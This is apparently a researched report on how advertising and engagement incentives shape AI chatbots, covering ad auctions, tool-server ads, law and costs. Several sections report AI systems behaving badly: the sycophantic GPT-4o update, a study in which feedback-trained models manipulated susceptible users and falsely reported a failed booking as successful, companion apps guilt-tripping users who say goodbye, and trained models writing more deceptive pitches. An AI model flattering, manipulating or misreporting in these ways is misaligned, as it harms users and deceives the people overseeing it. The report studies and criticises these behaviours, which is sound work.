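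The follow-up found the same problem with payday lenders. The two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, promoted them in all 200 trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted promotions with a keyword search, so a few may have been warnings against the lenders. They did not test any user requests in this experiment. They argue that someone in financial distress cannot shop around, and that the only protection is to train models not to recommend such loans.

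### Ads that AI agents read

An *AI agent* is a system that carries out tasks for a user, such as searching for a product and comparing shops. It often uses outside tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A tool's reply goes to the AI model that writes the user's answer, so an ad in that reply can influence the answer even if the company that made the agent sells no advertising.

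In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) looked for ads that already exist rather than running an experiment. In November 2026 they examined 101,363 tool servers that anyone could connect to and found signs of advertising on 579 (0.57%). They received actual ads from 226.

This kind of advertising is still rare, though the researchers found 173 ad networks that target AI agents or chat apps. The count leaves out servers that require a login. It also gives an unused server the same weight as a popular one, so it doesn't measure how often agents encounter ads.

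Only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads checked had an explicit label such as "Sponsored", and 64.9% of the links hid their destination. Many tools returned different ads when the question showed an intention to buy, but none changed how it labelled them. Ordinary ad-blocking lists recognised fewer than 5% of the links, partly because many went first to the tool operator's own site.

Most of the ads whose source the researchers could identify were affiliate links, which earn the tool's operator a commission, as they do for the review sites that fill search results. Some of the links probably lead to products that the tool would have listed anyway, but others may be there for the commission.

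Sponsorship labels may be more useful to agents than to people. Pouryousef and colleagues cite experiments in which agents were less likely to choose an item marked "Sponsored". This effect was weaker when the agent was told it worked for a booking platform. But a label that the agent reads may not reach the user, because the model can leave it out of its answer.

Pouryousef and colleagues propose adding a standard marker to each paid item in a tool's reply. The marker would give the advertiser's name, the reason for showing the ad, the commercial relationship and the link's real destination. The user's app could then display these details whatever the model wrote. The proposal relies on operators to fill in the marker honestly, but anyone could check some of their claims against the links.

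### An auction that screens out ads

If companies do sell places inside answers, they could at least reject ads that make the answer worse. Han and Dai (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Quality-Preserving LLM Advertising*, propose an auction with a minimum bid for each advertiser:

minimum bid = f(q₀) / qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the ad's relevance to the conversation, q₀ is the relevance of ad-free material such as an encyclopedia page, and f(q₀) is the value the company places on using that material instead. An advertiser has to bid more when its ad is less relevant.

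In one of Han and Dai's tests, a user asks what to visit in Hawaii. The ad-free material has a relevance of 0.80, and their formula, f(q₀) = 2q₀^0.8, gives it a value of about 1.67.

| Advertiser | Bid | Relevance | Minimum bid | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TropicStay (lodging) | 3 | 0.67 | 2.50 | Yes |
| SunWing (airline) | 3 | 0.62 | 2.70 | Yes |
| WanderBite (dining guide) | 2 | 0.61 | 2.74 | No |
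| GridPower | 1 | 0.59 | 2.84 | No |
| NovaSkin (skincare) | 2 | 0.49 | 3.41 | No |

The two remaining ads then compete with the ad-free material for each sentence of the answer. Higher relevance and higher bids improve an ad's chances, and under the payment rule, advertisers do best by bidding what a click is worth to them. By the paper's formulas, an ad wins the first sentence about 65% of the time.

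An earlier design put an ad in every sentence of a three-sentence answer. The new auction averages about two ads per answer, and its answers are closer to what the model would have written without ads. Two ads in three sentences is still a lot, and one sample answer from the new auction has a sentence that begins "Take off with SunWing Airlines, your trusted partner for seamless travel".

Companies may also have little reason to adopt the new design. With one auction for the whole answer, it earns more per ad but about 19% less per answer, because it shows fewer ads.

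The auction depends on the assumptions that the company can measure relevance and that the chance of a click rises in proportion to it. In the example, a dining guide and GridPower get almost the same score, 0.61 and 0.59. The company also has to decide in advance how much the ad-free material is worth, and the result is very sensitive to that number. If Han and Dai had set it a quarter higher, the auction would have rejected every ad. A company that earns money from the ads has a reason to set it low.

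The minimum bid doesn't guarantee relevance either, since NovaSkin could get into the Hawaii answer by raising its bid to 3.50. Han and Dai measure quality by how similar the answer is to one without ads, not by whether it gives good advice. A few caveats about a rival's product might hardly change the similarity score but could change what the user buys. As in a search auction, a payday lender could win by bidding high, and its ad would count as relevant to someone short of money.

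## AI systems trained to keep people talking

When ads run below a chatbot's answers, as in ChatGPT, the company earns more if people send more messages, whatever the answers recommend. It could therefore train the chatbot to keep people talking, much as social networks rank posts for engagement. At least one company has openly done this. When choosing between versions of ChatGPT, OpenAI has used data on how often people return, though it started doing so before it sold any ads.

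### How use becomes a training signal

After a language model has learned from a large body of text, companies train it further on feedback. The model writes several replies to a message, software scores them, and training makes replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score can combine many signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Companies then run A/B tests, in which they give different versions to random groups of users and compare how the groups rate and use them.

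A company can count engagement towards the score used to train a model, or use it to choose which version to release. If flattery raises the score, training makes it more common, even if nobody tells the model to flatter people.

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, chose replies by how likely they were to keep the user talking. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled a reply as engaging if the user then sent a set number of further messages, such as two. They trained a second model, called a reward model, on millions of real chats to predict this label. The chatbot then wrote four replies to each message, and the app showed the user the one that the reward model scored highest.

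In a month-long test on new users, the researchers compared three reward models with having none:

| The app picked the reply most likely to | Conversation length | Users who came back on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the conversation going | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Satisfy the user enough not to ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations most did the least to bring people back. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the second and third reward models may be equally good at bringing people back. In a separate test, picking replies likely to get the top star rating hardly changed the length of conversations. High ratings, long conversations and return visits are therefore separate outcomes, at least for this app and the weak model it used in 2023.

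*Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (2024) found a similar pattern among users of Zo, an older Microsoft chatbot. People who had very long sessions came back less often. This is only a correlation, and some of these users may have satisfied their curiosity in one sitting.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it much more prone to *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, it validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company showed its first ads more than nine months later.

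OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An invented example shows how that can happen:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.90 | 0.70 |
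| Chance of a thumbs-up | 60% | 80% |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Total if ratings count for 60% | 0.72 | 0.76 |

Once ratings count for more than half the total score, training favours the flattering reply, even though the company still values accuracy and most people would give the honest reply a thumbs-up.

The A/B test did not reveal the sycophancy, because the people who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the new version.

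Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, cite four OpenAI employees and add that people were more likely to return daily to this version than to the others in the test. In its account, OpenAI says only that it looks at "usage patterns", among other things, in its A/B tests.

Many users complained about the flattery as soon as the update came out, but the March version that OpenAI went back to was also too sycophantic, as Sam Altman acknowledged. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, since some of its hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

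In a study that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because people who are already lonely use chatbots more.

### Usage targets after GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and better at recognising users in distress. Some users found it cold. By October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, had told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. His message linked to a list of goals, including increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

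According to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), Altman asked for "better use of user signals" in his "code red" memo that December. Those signals include one-click ratings, which had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic but had also greatly increased the number of daily users. A person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now get the benefits.

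The immediate pressure came from rivals. Fortune (2025) reported that the memo, which also paused work on advertising, promised a model that would beat Google's Gemini 3 in internal tests.

OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT since it began showing ads don't suggest that it is simply trying to make chats longer. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, four days after the first ads appeared, despite protests from users who missed the model's warmth. About 0.1% of users, or roughly 100,000 people according to Fortune (2026), still chose it every day. OpenAI had offered the model only to paying customers since the previous August, so some of the strongest demand for it came from subscribers.

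In March, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…" in ChatGPT's answers, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. A company that mainly wanted more messages to put ads beside would have had a reason to keep those phrases. But they may have annoyed some people enough to drive them away, in which case removing them was also good for business.

### Learning whom to manipulate

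The people who complained about GPT-4o could see what was wrong with it. A model could also behave badly only with the few people who reward it for behaving badly, and most users would not see it. Suppose 98 out of 100 users give a thumbs-up to sound advice, while the other two give one only when the chatbot encourages a bad habit. A model that always gives sound advice gets 98 thumbs-ups, while one that can identify the other two users and encourages their bad habits gets 100.

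Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training on user feedback can teach a chatbot to encourage harmful behavior. They took a small Llama model that Meta had already trained to be safe and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drugs or theft. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and give the rest appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity did not change.

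In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip for a user, who could not see that the booking system had failed. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. The researchers then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Mixing in ordinary safety training did not help much either.

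The study involved no real users, and the researchers wrote the susceptible users' backgrounds to suggest that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The method still worked when the model was not told that these users were gullible. A commercial chatbot that remembers past conversations may have plenty of similar clues about its users. OpenAI says that memory made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect.

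### When people try to say goodbye

Companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, have an especially strong reason to prolong conversations. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when someone tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then said goodbye. The researchers counted replies that used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user from leaving, such as "You're leaving already?"

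| App | Ads at the time | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | 31% |
| Character.ai | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The apps with ads averaged 43% and those without averaged 19%, or 29% without Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. This fits the idea that ads make the problem worse, but three apps in each group are too few to show it. Chai carried ads and had trained its chatbots for engagement, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps that were more commercial than Flourish. All five also sold premium extras.

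The characters differed too. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers chatted with popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend might object to a goodbye on any app. The study also can't show whether the companies trained their chatbots to object to goodbyes. The models may have learned to do so from fiction or from the way people talk to each other.

An experiment with 1,161 American adults showed that the tactics work, at least briefly. Each person chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got one of six replies. After a polite farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds on average. If the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages instead of 0.2. If it pretended to grab them by the arm, they stayed for 63 seconds.

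Curiosity and anger explained much of the extra use, but enjoyment did not, and many people kept replying out of politeness. The researchers read 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. The extra messages are much like the excess posts in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, since they count as engagement but are worth little to the user.

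In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app and to criticise it to others, especially when the replies were needy or coercive. The tactics would therefore do well in an A/B test that counted messages for a day, but might not in one that counted subscribers or ad views over a year. People in the experiments were paid to talk to a chatbot they had not used before, so the results may differ for someone who has used a companion for months.

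### Models that compete for an audience

Companies also use AI to write sales pitches and social media posts, which compete for attention. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns from this competition. The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write product pitches, statements for election candidates and posts about news stories. An audience of 20 simulated people chose between pairs of texts and gave their reasons, and the models learned from both the choices and the reasons. GPT-4o then checked the texts for misleading claims.

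The table shows the results for this method. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained and untrained versions equally.

| | Win rate after training | Misleading texts before | Misleading texts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
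| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one pitch, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. The paper's most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's social media posts. Llama's posts became both more accurate and more popular, so a model can win an audience without becoming more deceptive.

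The abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The sales gain measures how often the audience preferred a pitch. The 14% rise in deception is an increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, which is smaller than the variation between repeated runs of the check.

The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of giving them biographies, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric still increased. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

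The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56% of the time. But they were not spending their own money, and a customer who received a case made of a different material than described could return it and leave a bad review.

If two rival sellers both trained their models in this way, each would again win about half the time, but buyers would see more misleading pitches. Unless better pitches also attracted new customers, the sellers would face the same prisoner's dilemma as in combative advertising, with added harm to buyers.

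### How much advertising would add

None of these cases isolates the effect of advertising. Subscriptions also reward companies for keeping users. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) plays down time spent, as the company's later advertising principles do. But it says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and it links usefulness to people's decision to subscribe.

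The absence of ads in 2025 does not rule out advertising as a motive either. A free user who never subscribes brings in no money without ads, so a company may want more free users partly because it expects to show them ads later. OpenAI was already working on advertising when Altman told staff to delay it.

As with social media, longer use is worth more to a company that shows ads than to one that sells subscriptions, and Chai's results give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Multiplying the changes in conversation length and retention gives an estimate of the change in total messages, assuming that people who return start equally many conversations. The first reward model raises this estimate by 39%, the second by 29% and the one that combines them by 52%. Between the first two, a company that shows ads would prefer the one that prolongs conversations, while a company that sells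 subscriptions would prefer the one that brings more people back. But the combined model did best on both measures, so either company would choose it.

A better test would compare two versions of the same chatbot, one trained and selected for ad revenue and the other for subscription renewals. Comparing ChatGPT's free and paid users would not be enough. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it did not offer the model to logged-out users or those on the Free and Go plans, the same people who see ads. Any difference in sycophancy could therefore come from the models instead of the ads.

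## Costs, competition and rules that may restrain AI advertising

An extra hour of scrolling costs Facebook very little, but a chatbot company pays for computing every time its model answers. Longer chats therefore make money only if the ads beside them earn more than the answers cost.

### What an answer costs and what its ads earn

*Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) calculates the cost of an answer from AI companies' prices per token, a fragment of a word. A 2,000-token prompt with a 500-token answer costs 0.045 cents on Anthropic's small Haiku 5.5 model and 0.9 cents on Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If Argon first generates 10,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, the cost rises to 10.9 cents.

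Rijo puts the price of chatbot ads at $25 per thousand views, within the $15 to $40 range that The Keyword reported in April, after a launch price of $60. At $25, if ads appear on 13% of answers, as in Robinson's June count, the average answer earns 0.325 cents.

| | Cost of an answer | Gain or loss per answer | Ad price needed to break even, per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0.045 cents | +0.28 cents | $3.50 |
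| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.9 cents | −0.58 cents | $69 |
| Gemini 4 Argon with long reasoning | 10.9 cents | −10.6 cents | $840 |

A company would gain from keeping people talking if it used the small model, but would lose money on every extra message with the larger one. The comparison uses list prices, which can be higher or lower than the cost of running the model, and neither model is OpenAI's.

Very long chats cost more per answer because the model has to process the earlier conversation each time. At Haiku's prices, an answer that follows 30,000 tokens of conversation would cost as much as its ads earn. Companies can raise this break-even length by storing some of the model's earlier computation.

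### How fast the cost is falling

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. At that rate, an answer as good as Argon's would cost less than its ads earn within five months, or within about 16 months if it used long reasoning. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. Two years later, it slows to 4.7-fold a year, and at that rate the two waits would be eight and 27 months.

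The benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, so they may be a poor guide to the cost of advice about a sofa. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, uses the posted prices of 3,208 models and finds a much slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices roughly halving each year, though this result changes a lot when suspect benchmarks are left out. Zhu also finds that the price of a completed task has stopped falling, because newer models use more tokens to reason.

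That last finding matters less for ads than it seems to, because a company decides how much reasoning to give free users, and someone chatting about a breakup does not need 10,000 tokens of it. The conversations that are easiest to prolong may also be among the cheapest to supply. Cost restrains ad-funded use of the best models, but it may no longer restrain ordinary chat with a small model.

High costs can also make the free service worse. At an ad price of $25 per thousand views, Argon's answers without long reasoning would break even if 36% of them carried an ad, so a company that wanted to offer a good free model would have a reason to show more ads. *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026) reports that ads were also becoming more common in retail chats among American desktop users. A company can instead give free users a cheaper model, as Google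 did in October 2026 when it limited free Gemini accounts to Flash-Lite.

### Whether advertisers will keep paying

The calculation assumes that ad prices won't fall, but they may. Maximilian Kaiser and Christian Schulze studied sales at online shops as ChatGPT's ads spread from country to country. In the United States, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought a shop $0.89 in revenue, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026). Most advertisers in the data got no sales from ChatGPT ad visits, according to Southern's *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S* (2026).

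Kaiser and Schulze calculate that a click on a ChatGPT ad would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as a Google ad. The largest advertiser whose costs are public paid $1.72 per click. If prices fell by that proportion, the average answer would earn about 0.05 cents, barely enough to pay for an answer from Haiku. However, one account may not be typical, and OpenAI has had much less time than Google to learn which ads to show.

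They also estimate that ads bring in about $1 a year per free user, while answering that user's questions costs about $5. The average includes people in countries that had no ads yet, and OpenAI's ad revenue has roughly tripled since August, so the gap is probably smaller now. OpenAI's projections imply about $40 in ad revenue per free user in 2030. OpenAI could reach that by matching ads better or showing more of them. It could also put ads inside its answers, where experiments suggest they would be more persuasive and harder to notice.

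### Income from subscribers and businesses

Ads will provide less than 3% of OpenAI's revenue in 2026. In *A milestone in expanding access to AI*, the company calls advertising "one pillar" of its business, alongside subscriptions, services for businesses, and developers' use of its models.

This revenue mix gives OpenAI a reason to be careful. If making its ads more intrusive raised ad revenue by 10%, OpenAI would bring in less than $100 million more in 2026. Leaving costs aside, it would lose as much if annoyed customers reduced its other sales by 0.3%. If ads provided half its revenue, other sales would have to fall by 10% to cancel the gain.

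OpenAI wants ads to supply a larger share of its revenue, and reportedly aims to earn $100 billion a year from them by 2030. Investors will expect growth, whether from ads or elsewhere. *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026) compares the $1 billion run rate with a company valuation of $852 billion.

Subscribers and business customers also protect free users less than they might, because they don't see the ads. A company can fill its free plan with ads without changing the product its best customers pay for, and the ads may even persuade more people to upgrade. But if a business learned that advertisers were secretly paying to influence free answers, it might also doubt the answers it was paying for.

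### Leaving a chatbot that knows you

The collective trap that Bursztyn and colleagues describe should be much weaker for chatbots, because most people use them alone and don't miss out socially by leaving.

A chatbot's memory could make its users reluctant to switch. Barcay (2025), in *Advertising is Coming to AI. It's Going to Be a Disaster*, describes a "race for context", in which companies compete to learn users' goals, personality and habits of mind. Barcay, who runs the Center for Humane Technology, a group critical of social media, is mainly worried that this knowledge makes manipulation easier. But it also makes leaving harder, because users would have to tell a new chatbot about their back pain or half-finished novel all over again. If that knowledge is worth $3 a month to a user, the company can show them ads they would pay up to $3 a month to avoid before an equally good ad-free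 rival becomes more attractive.

What a chatbot remembers about a user is easier to move to a competitor than a circle of friends on a social network. Users can ask a chatbot to write out what it knows about them and paste the result into another one. European law also gives people a right to a copy of the personal data they have provided. Habit may do more than stored memory to keep users with one chatbot, since many people never try a second.

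Kaiser and Schulze have some evidence on whether ads drive people away. When ads arrived in a country, visits to shops from ChatGPT's ordinary links fell by an estimated 6 to 8%, and the people who still came were as likely to buy as before. Kaiser and Schulze followed 1,898 shops through the rollout and used the European Union, which had no ads until two days after their data ended, as a comparison group. They also compared visits from ChatGPT's ordinary links with visits from Google's, to rule out changes in a shop's general popularity.

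Some users may have turned to other services or stopped asking ChatGPT about shopping. Others may have clicked on an ad instead of an ordinary link, which wouldn't mean they had left ChatGPT. The data cover at most six and a half months of ads, whereas Pandora's listeners took more than a year to react fully.

Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports that most members of a consumer panel would accept ads in exchange for free access, although they disliked ads that looked like information. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people preferred an ad-supported plan as a compromise between a free plan and a subscription. People often pick the middle option, so they might choose differently if offered other plans.

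### Ad-free rivals and open models

Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads, and ran a Super Bowl commercial mocking ads in chatbots. The New Republic's *AI Is Going to Revolutionize Advertising in the Worst Imaginable Way* predicts that companies like Anthropic will probably have to run ads too, unless they find another way to pay for their computers.

Falling computing costs make this less certain, because they make ads profitable but also make ad-free chatbots cheaper to offer. Computing for someone who gets 30 answers a day would cost about 41 cents a month at Haiku's prices, or $8.10 at Argon's. Ads on those answers would earn about $2.90. A company could offer an ad-free chatbot of Haiku's standard for a dollar or two a month and still cover its computing.

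Television and social media had no such close substitute, because a rival needed its own programmes or many users of its own. But even a small fee puts people off. Most people did not pay to join the state do-not-call lists, and almost nobody in Europe has bought Meta's ad-free plan.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also limit how bad ad-funded chatbots can get. Epoch AI found in its review of 2025 that the best ones that run on a home computer's graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models. Someone with a suitable computer can use one without ads, whatever OpenAI or Google decides. Others need a company to run the model for them, and that company might sell ads too. Most people will also use whatever comes with their phone, which is why Google paid so much to be the default search engine.

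### Assistants that filter ads

An AI assistant could also protect its user from other companies' ads. It might read ten cluttered web pages and return only the facts, or check another chatbot's answer and remove the sales talk. At Haiku's prices, rewriting a 500-token answer would cost about 0.03 cents. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) studies how to detect ads in AI-generated answers.

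A filter that removes sponsored sentences from a chatbot's answer can't add a cheaper flight that the chatbot never mentioned. To find that flight, the filter would have to do its own search, and then the user might as well ask it in the first place. An assistant that reads ads can also be attacked through them. Pouryousef and colleagues cite research on such attacks against AI agents that browse the web.

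OpenAI has little reason to build a filter that hides its own ads, so people would need an independent assistant. Phone apps also let outside software change less of what appears on the screen than web browsers do. If such filters became common, companies would have more reason to mix ads into the answers, where they are harder to detect. Websites would also lose ad revenue, and the research by Shiller and colleagues suggests that some would then get worse.

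### Whether AI will repeat the history of social media

In 2024 Sam Altman shared the critics' unease, saying that "ads plus AI is sort of uniquely unsettling to me" because he would not like having to work out who had paid to influence an answer. He also called advertising a last resort. OpenAI now argues that ads do not affect ChatGPT's answers and that they help to pay for free access. This position is compatible with Altman's concern about paid influence as long as the ads stay outside the answers, but a $100 billion target for the advertising business is harder to reconcile with his description of ads as a last resort.

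The argument about access is reasonable but easy to overstate. Kaiser and Schulze estimated that ads covered only about a fifth of the computing cost of free users. Investors and paying customers paid the rest, as they had for the three years before ads began, but they may not want to keep paying forever.

When Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI, she expected its first ads to follow the company's principles but worried that later ones might not, because the ad business would give OpenAI strong reasons to override its own rules. Her concern has only partly come true so far. OpenAI has relaxed some of its narrower limits but has not clearly broken a principle.

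Barcay expects AI companies to go through the platform decay that Doctorow describes. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders make a similar prediction in their Schneier on Security essay *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* They point out that Google's founders built a wonderful search engine that now serves the company's needs more than its users'.

The pattern comes from a few companies and does not show which conditions caused the decline. Facebook's users could not easily leave, and Google had illegal contracts that kept rivals out. If those conditions caused most of the decline, chatbots could avoid a similar one for as long as people can switch.

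In *Ads Are Coming to AI and None of Us Are Ready*, the advertising executive Joe Marchese (2025) takes a more hopeful lesson from the same history. He argues that bad ads ruined cable television, while Google succeeded because its search ads were useful and clearly marked, and he expects the winning AI company to follow Google. Wu would reply that Google marked its ads more clearly in its early years. Marchese's main fear is that AI companies will sell results instead of attention, for example by promising a restaurant chain that 100,000 people will try its burger this week. OpenAI already looks for likely buyers for advertisers, but says it does this only by choosing who sees an ad.

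Felix Simon, a researcher at the Reuters Institute in Oxford, thinks ads were always going to come to chatbots but their form is still open. Simon's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* places possible ads on a scale from obvious, like OpenAI's labelled boxes, to hidden, like a coffee brand that tops a list because it paid. Simon considers the hidden kind less likely because many countries ban it and users would be furious if they found out.

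Barcay worries about influence that such bans might miss. For example, someone might ask a chatbot how to do well in a job interview, and it might start by talking about clothes. No clothing company has paid for the answer, but if the chatbot's training rewarded ad revenue, it could learn that conversations about clothes earn more than conversations about practising answers. The ad below the answer would be labelled, but the advice would not, because it contains no paid content.

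### What the law says

The main rules and proposals in the United States and the European Union are:

| | Status in late 2026 | What it means for chatbot ads |
|---|---|---|
| US: Section 5 of the FTC Act | Law | Bans unfair or deceptive practices, probably including unlabelled paid recommendations |
| US: FTC policy on chatbot answers | Proposed in July 2026 | Concerns ideological bias, but could support cases about hidden sponsorship |
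| US: FTC rule on fake ads | Early notice in September 2026 | Could require ad platforms to act against impersonation scams |
| US: Youth AI Privacy Act | Bill | Would ban chatbot ads to minors |
| EU: Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | Law | Bans hidden ads and undisclosed payment for a higher place in search results |
| EU: General Data Protection Regulation | Law | Restricts the use of personal data, including chats, to personalise ads |
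| EU: Digital Services Act | Law | Makes online platforms label ads and say who paid; bans ads to minors based on profiling |
| EU: AI Act, Article 5 | Law | Bans manipulative AI techniques that cause significant harm |

A company that secretly sold places in its answers would therefore be taking a serious legal risk in both the United States and Europe. The FTC's July proposal might add to that risk. The agency said that companies whose chatbots give answers reflecting "ideological objectives" may be breaking the law, as Rozen and Godoy report in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* (2026). If steering users towards a political view without telling them is deceptive, secretly steering them towards a sponsor presumably is too.

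But the proposal may not last. Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares it to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television ads aimed at children for sugary foods, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

The notice about fake ads is at an even earlier stage. According to MediaPost's *FTC Considers Requiring Online Ad Platforms Combat Fake Ads* (2026), the FTC is concerned that search engines and social networks profit from scammers' ads as well as genuine ones. The bill on minors, introduced by Senator Edward Markey, would make OpenAI's current policy a legal duty. Markey has also questioned seven AI companies about their safeguards, according to *Monetizing Intelligence*.

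American states have been more active than Congress. Legislators introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). Several states also let residents opt out of targeted advertising, but the opt-out often covers less than that term suggests. Virginia's definition of targeted advertising, for example, excludes ads based on a person's current search or on their activity within the company's own app, and much of ChatGPT's targeting works this way.

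Europe's privacy rules have had a visible effect. When ads arrived there in August, OpenAI chose them by conversation topic and needed the user's consent to personalise them further, as O'Sullivan (2026) explains in *ChatGPT free for everyone but with advertising*. Other European rules fit chatbots less well. The Digital Services Act's main advertising duties apply to platforms that spread their users' content to the public, which is not what a chatbot mainly does. The AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to cases of significant harm, and under its preamble ordinary lawful advertising is not in itself manipulation.

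None of the rules in the table limits how many ads a chatbot may show, although American law sets such a limit for children's television. Most of the rules depend on disclosure, which did little to protect the book shoppers in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Regulators would probably need access to a company's systems to catch hidden payments.

Barcay wants companies to disclose what they train their models to achieve, which would at least show whether ad revenue was among the goals. Schneier and Sanders propose publicly funded AI models and bans on ads for dangerous products such as cigarettes. A product ban would be the easiest of these measures to enforce against labelled ads, because anyone who saw a forbidden ad could report it. Payday loans would be a good first product to ban from ads, because chatbots readily promoted them in experiments.
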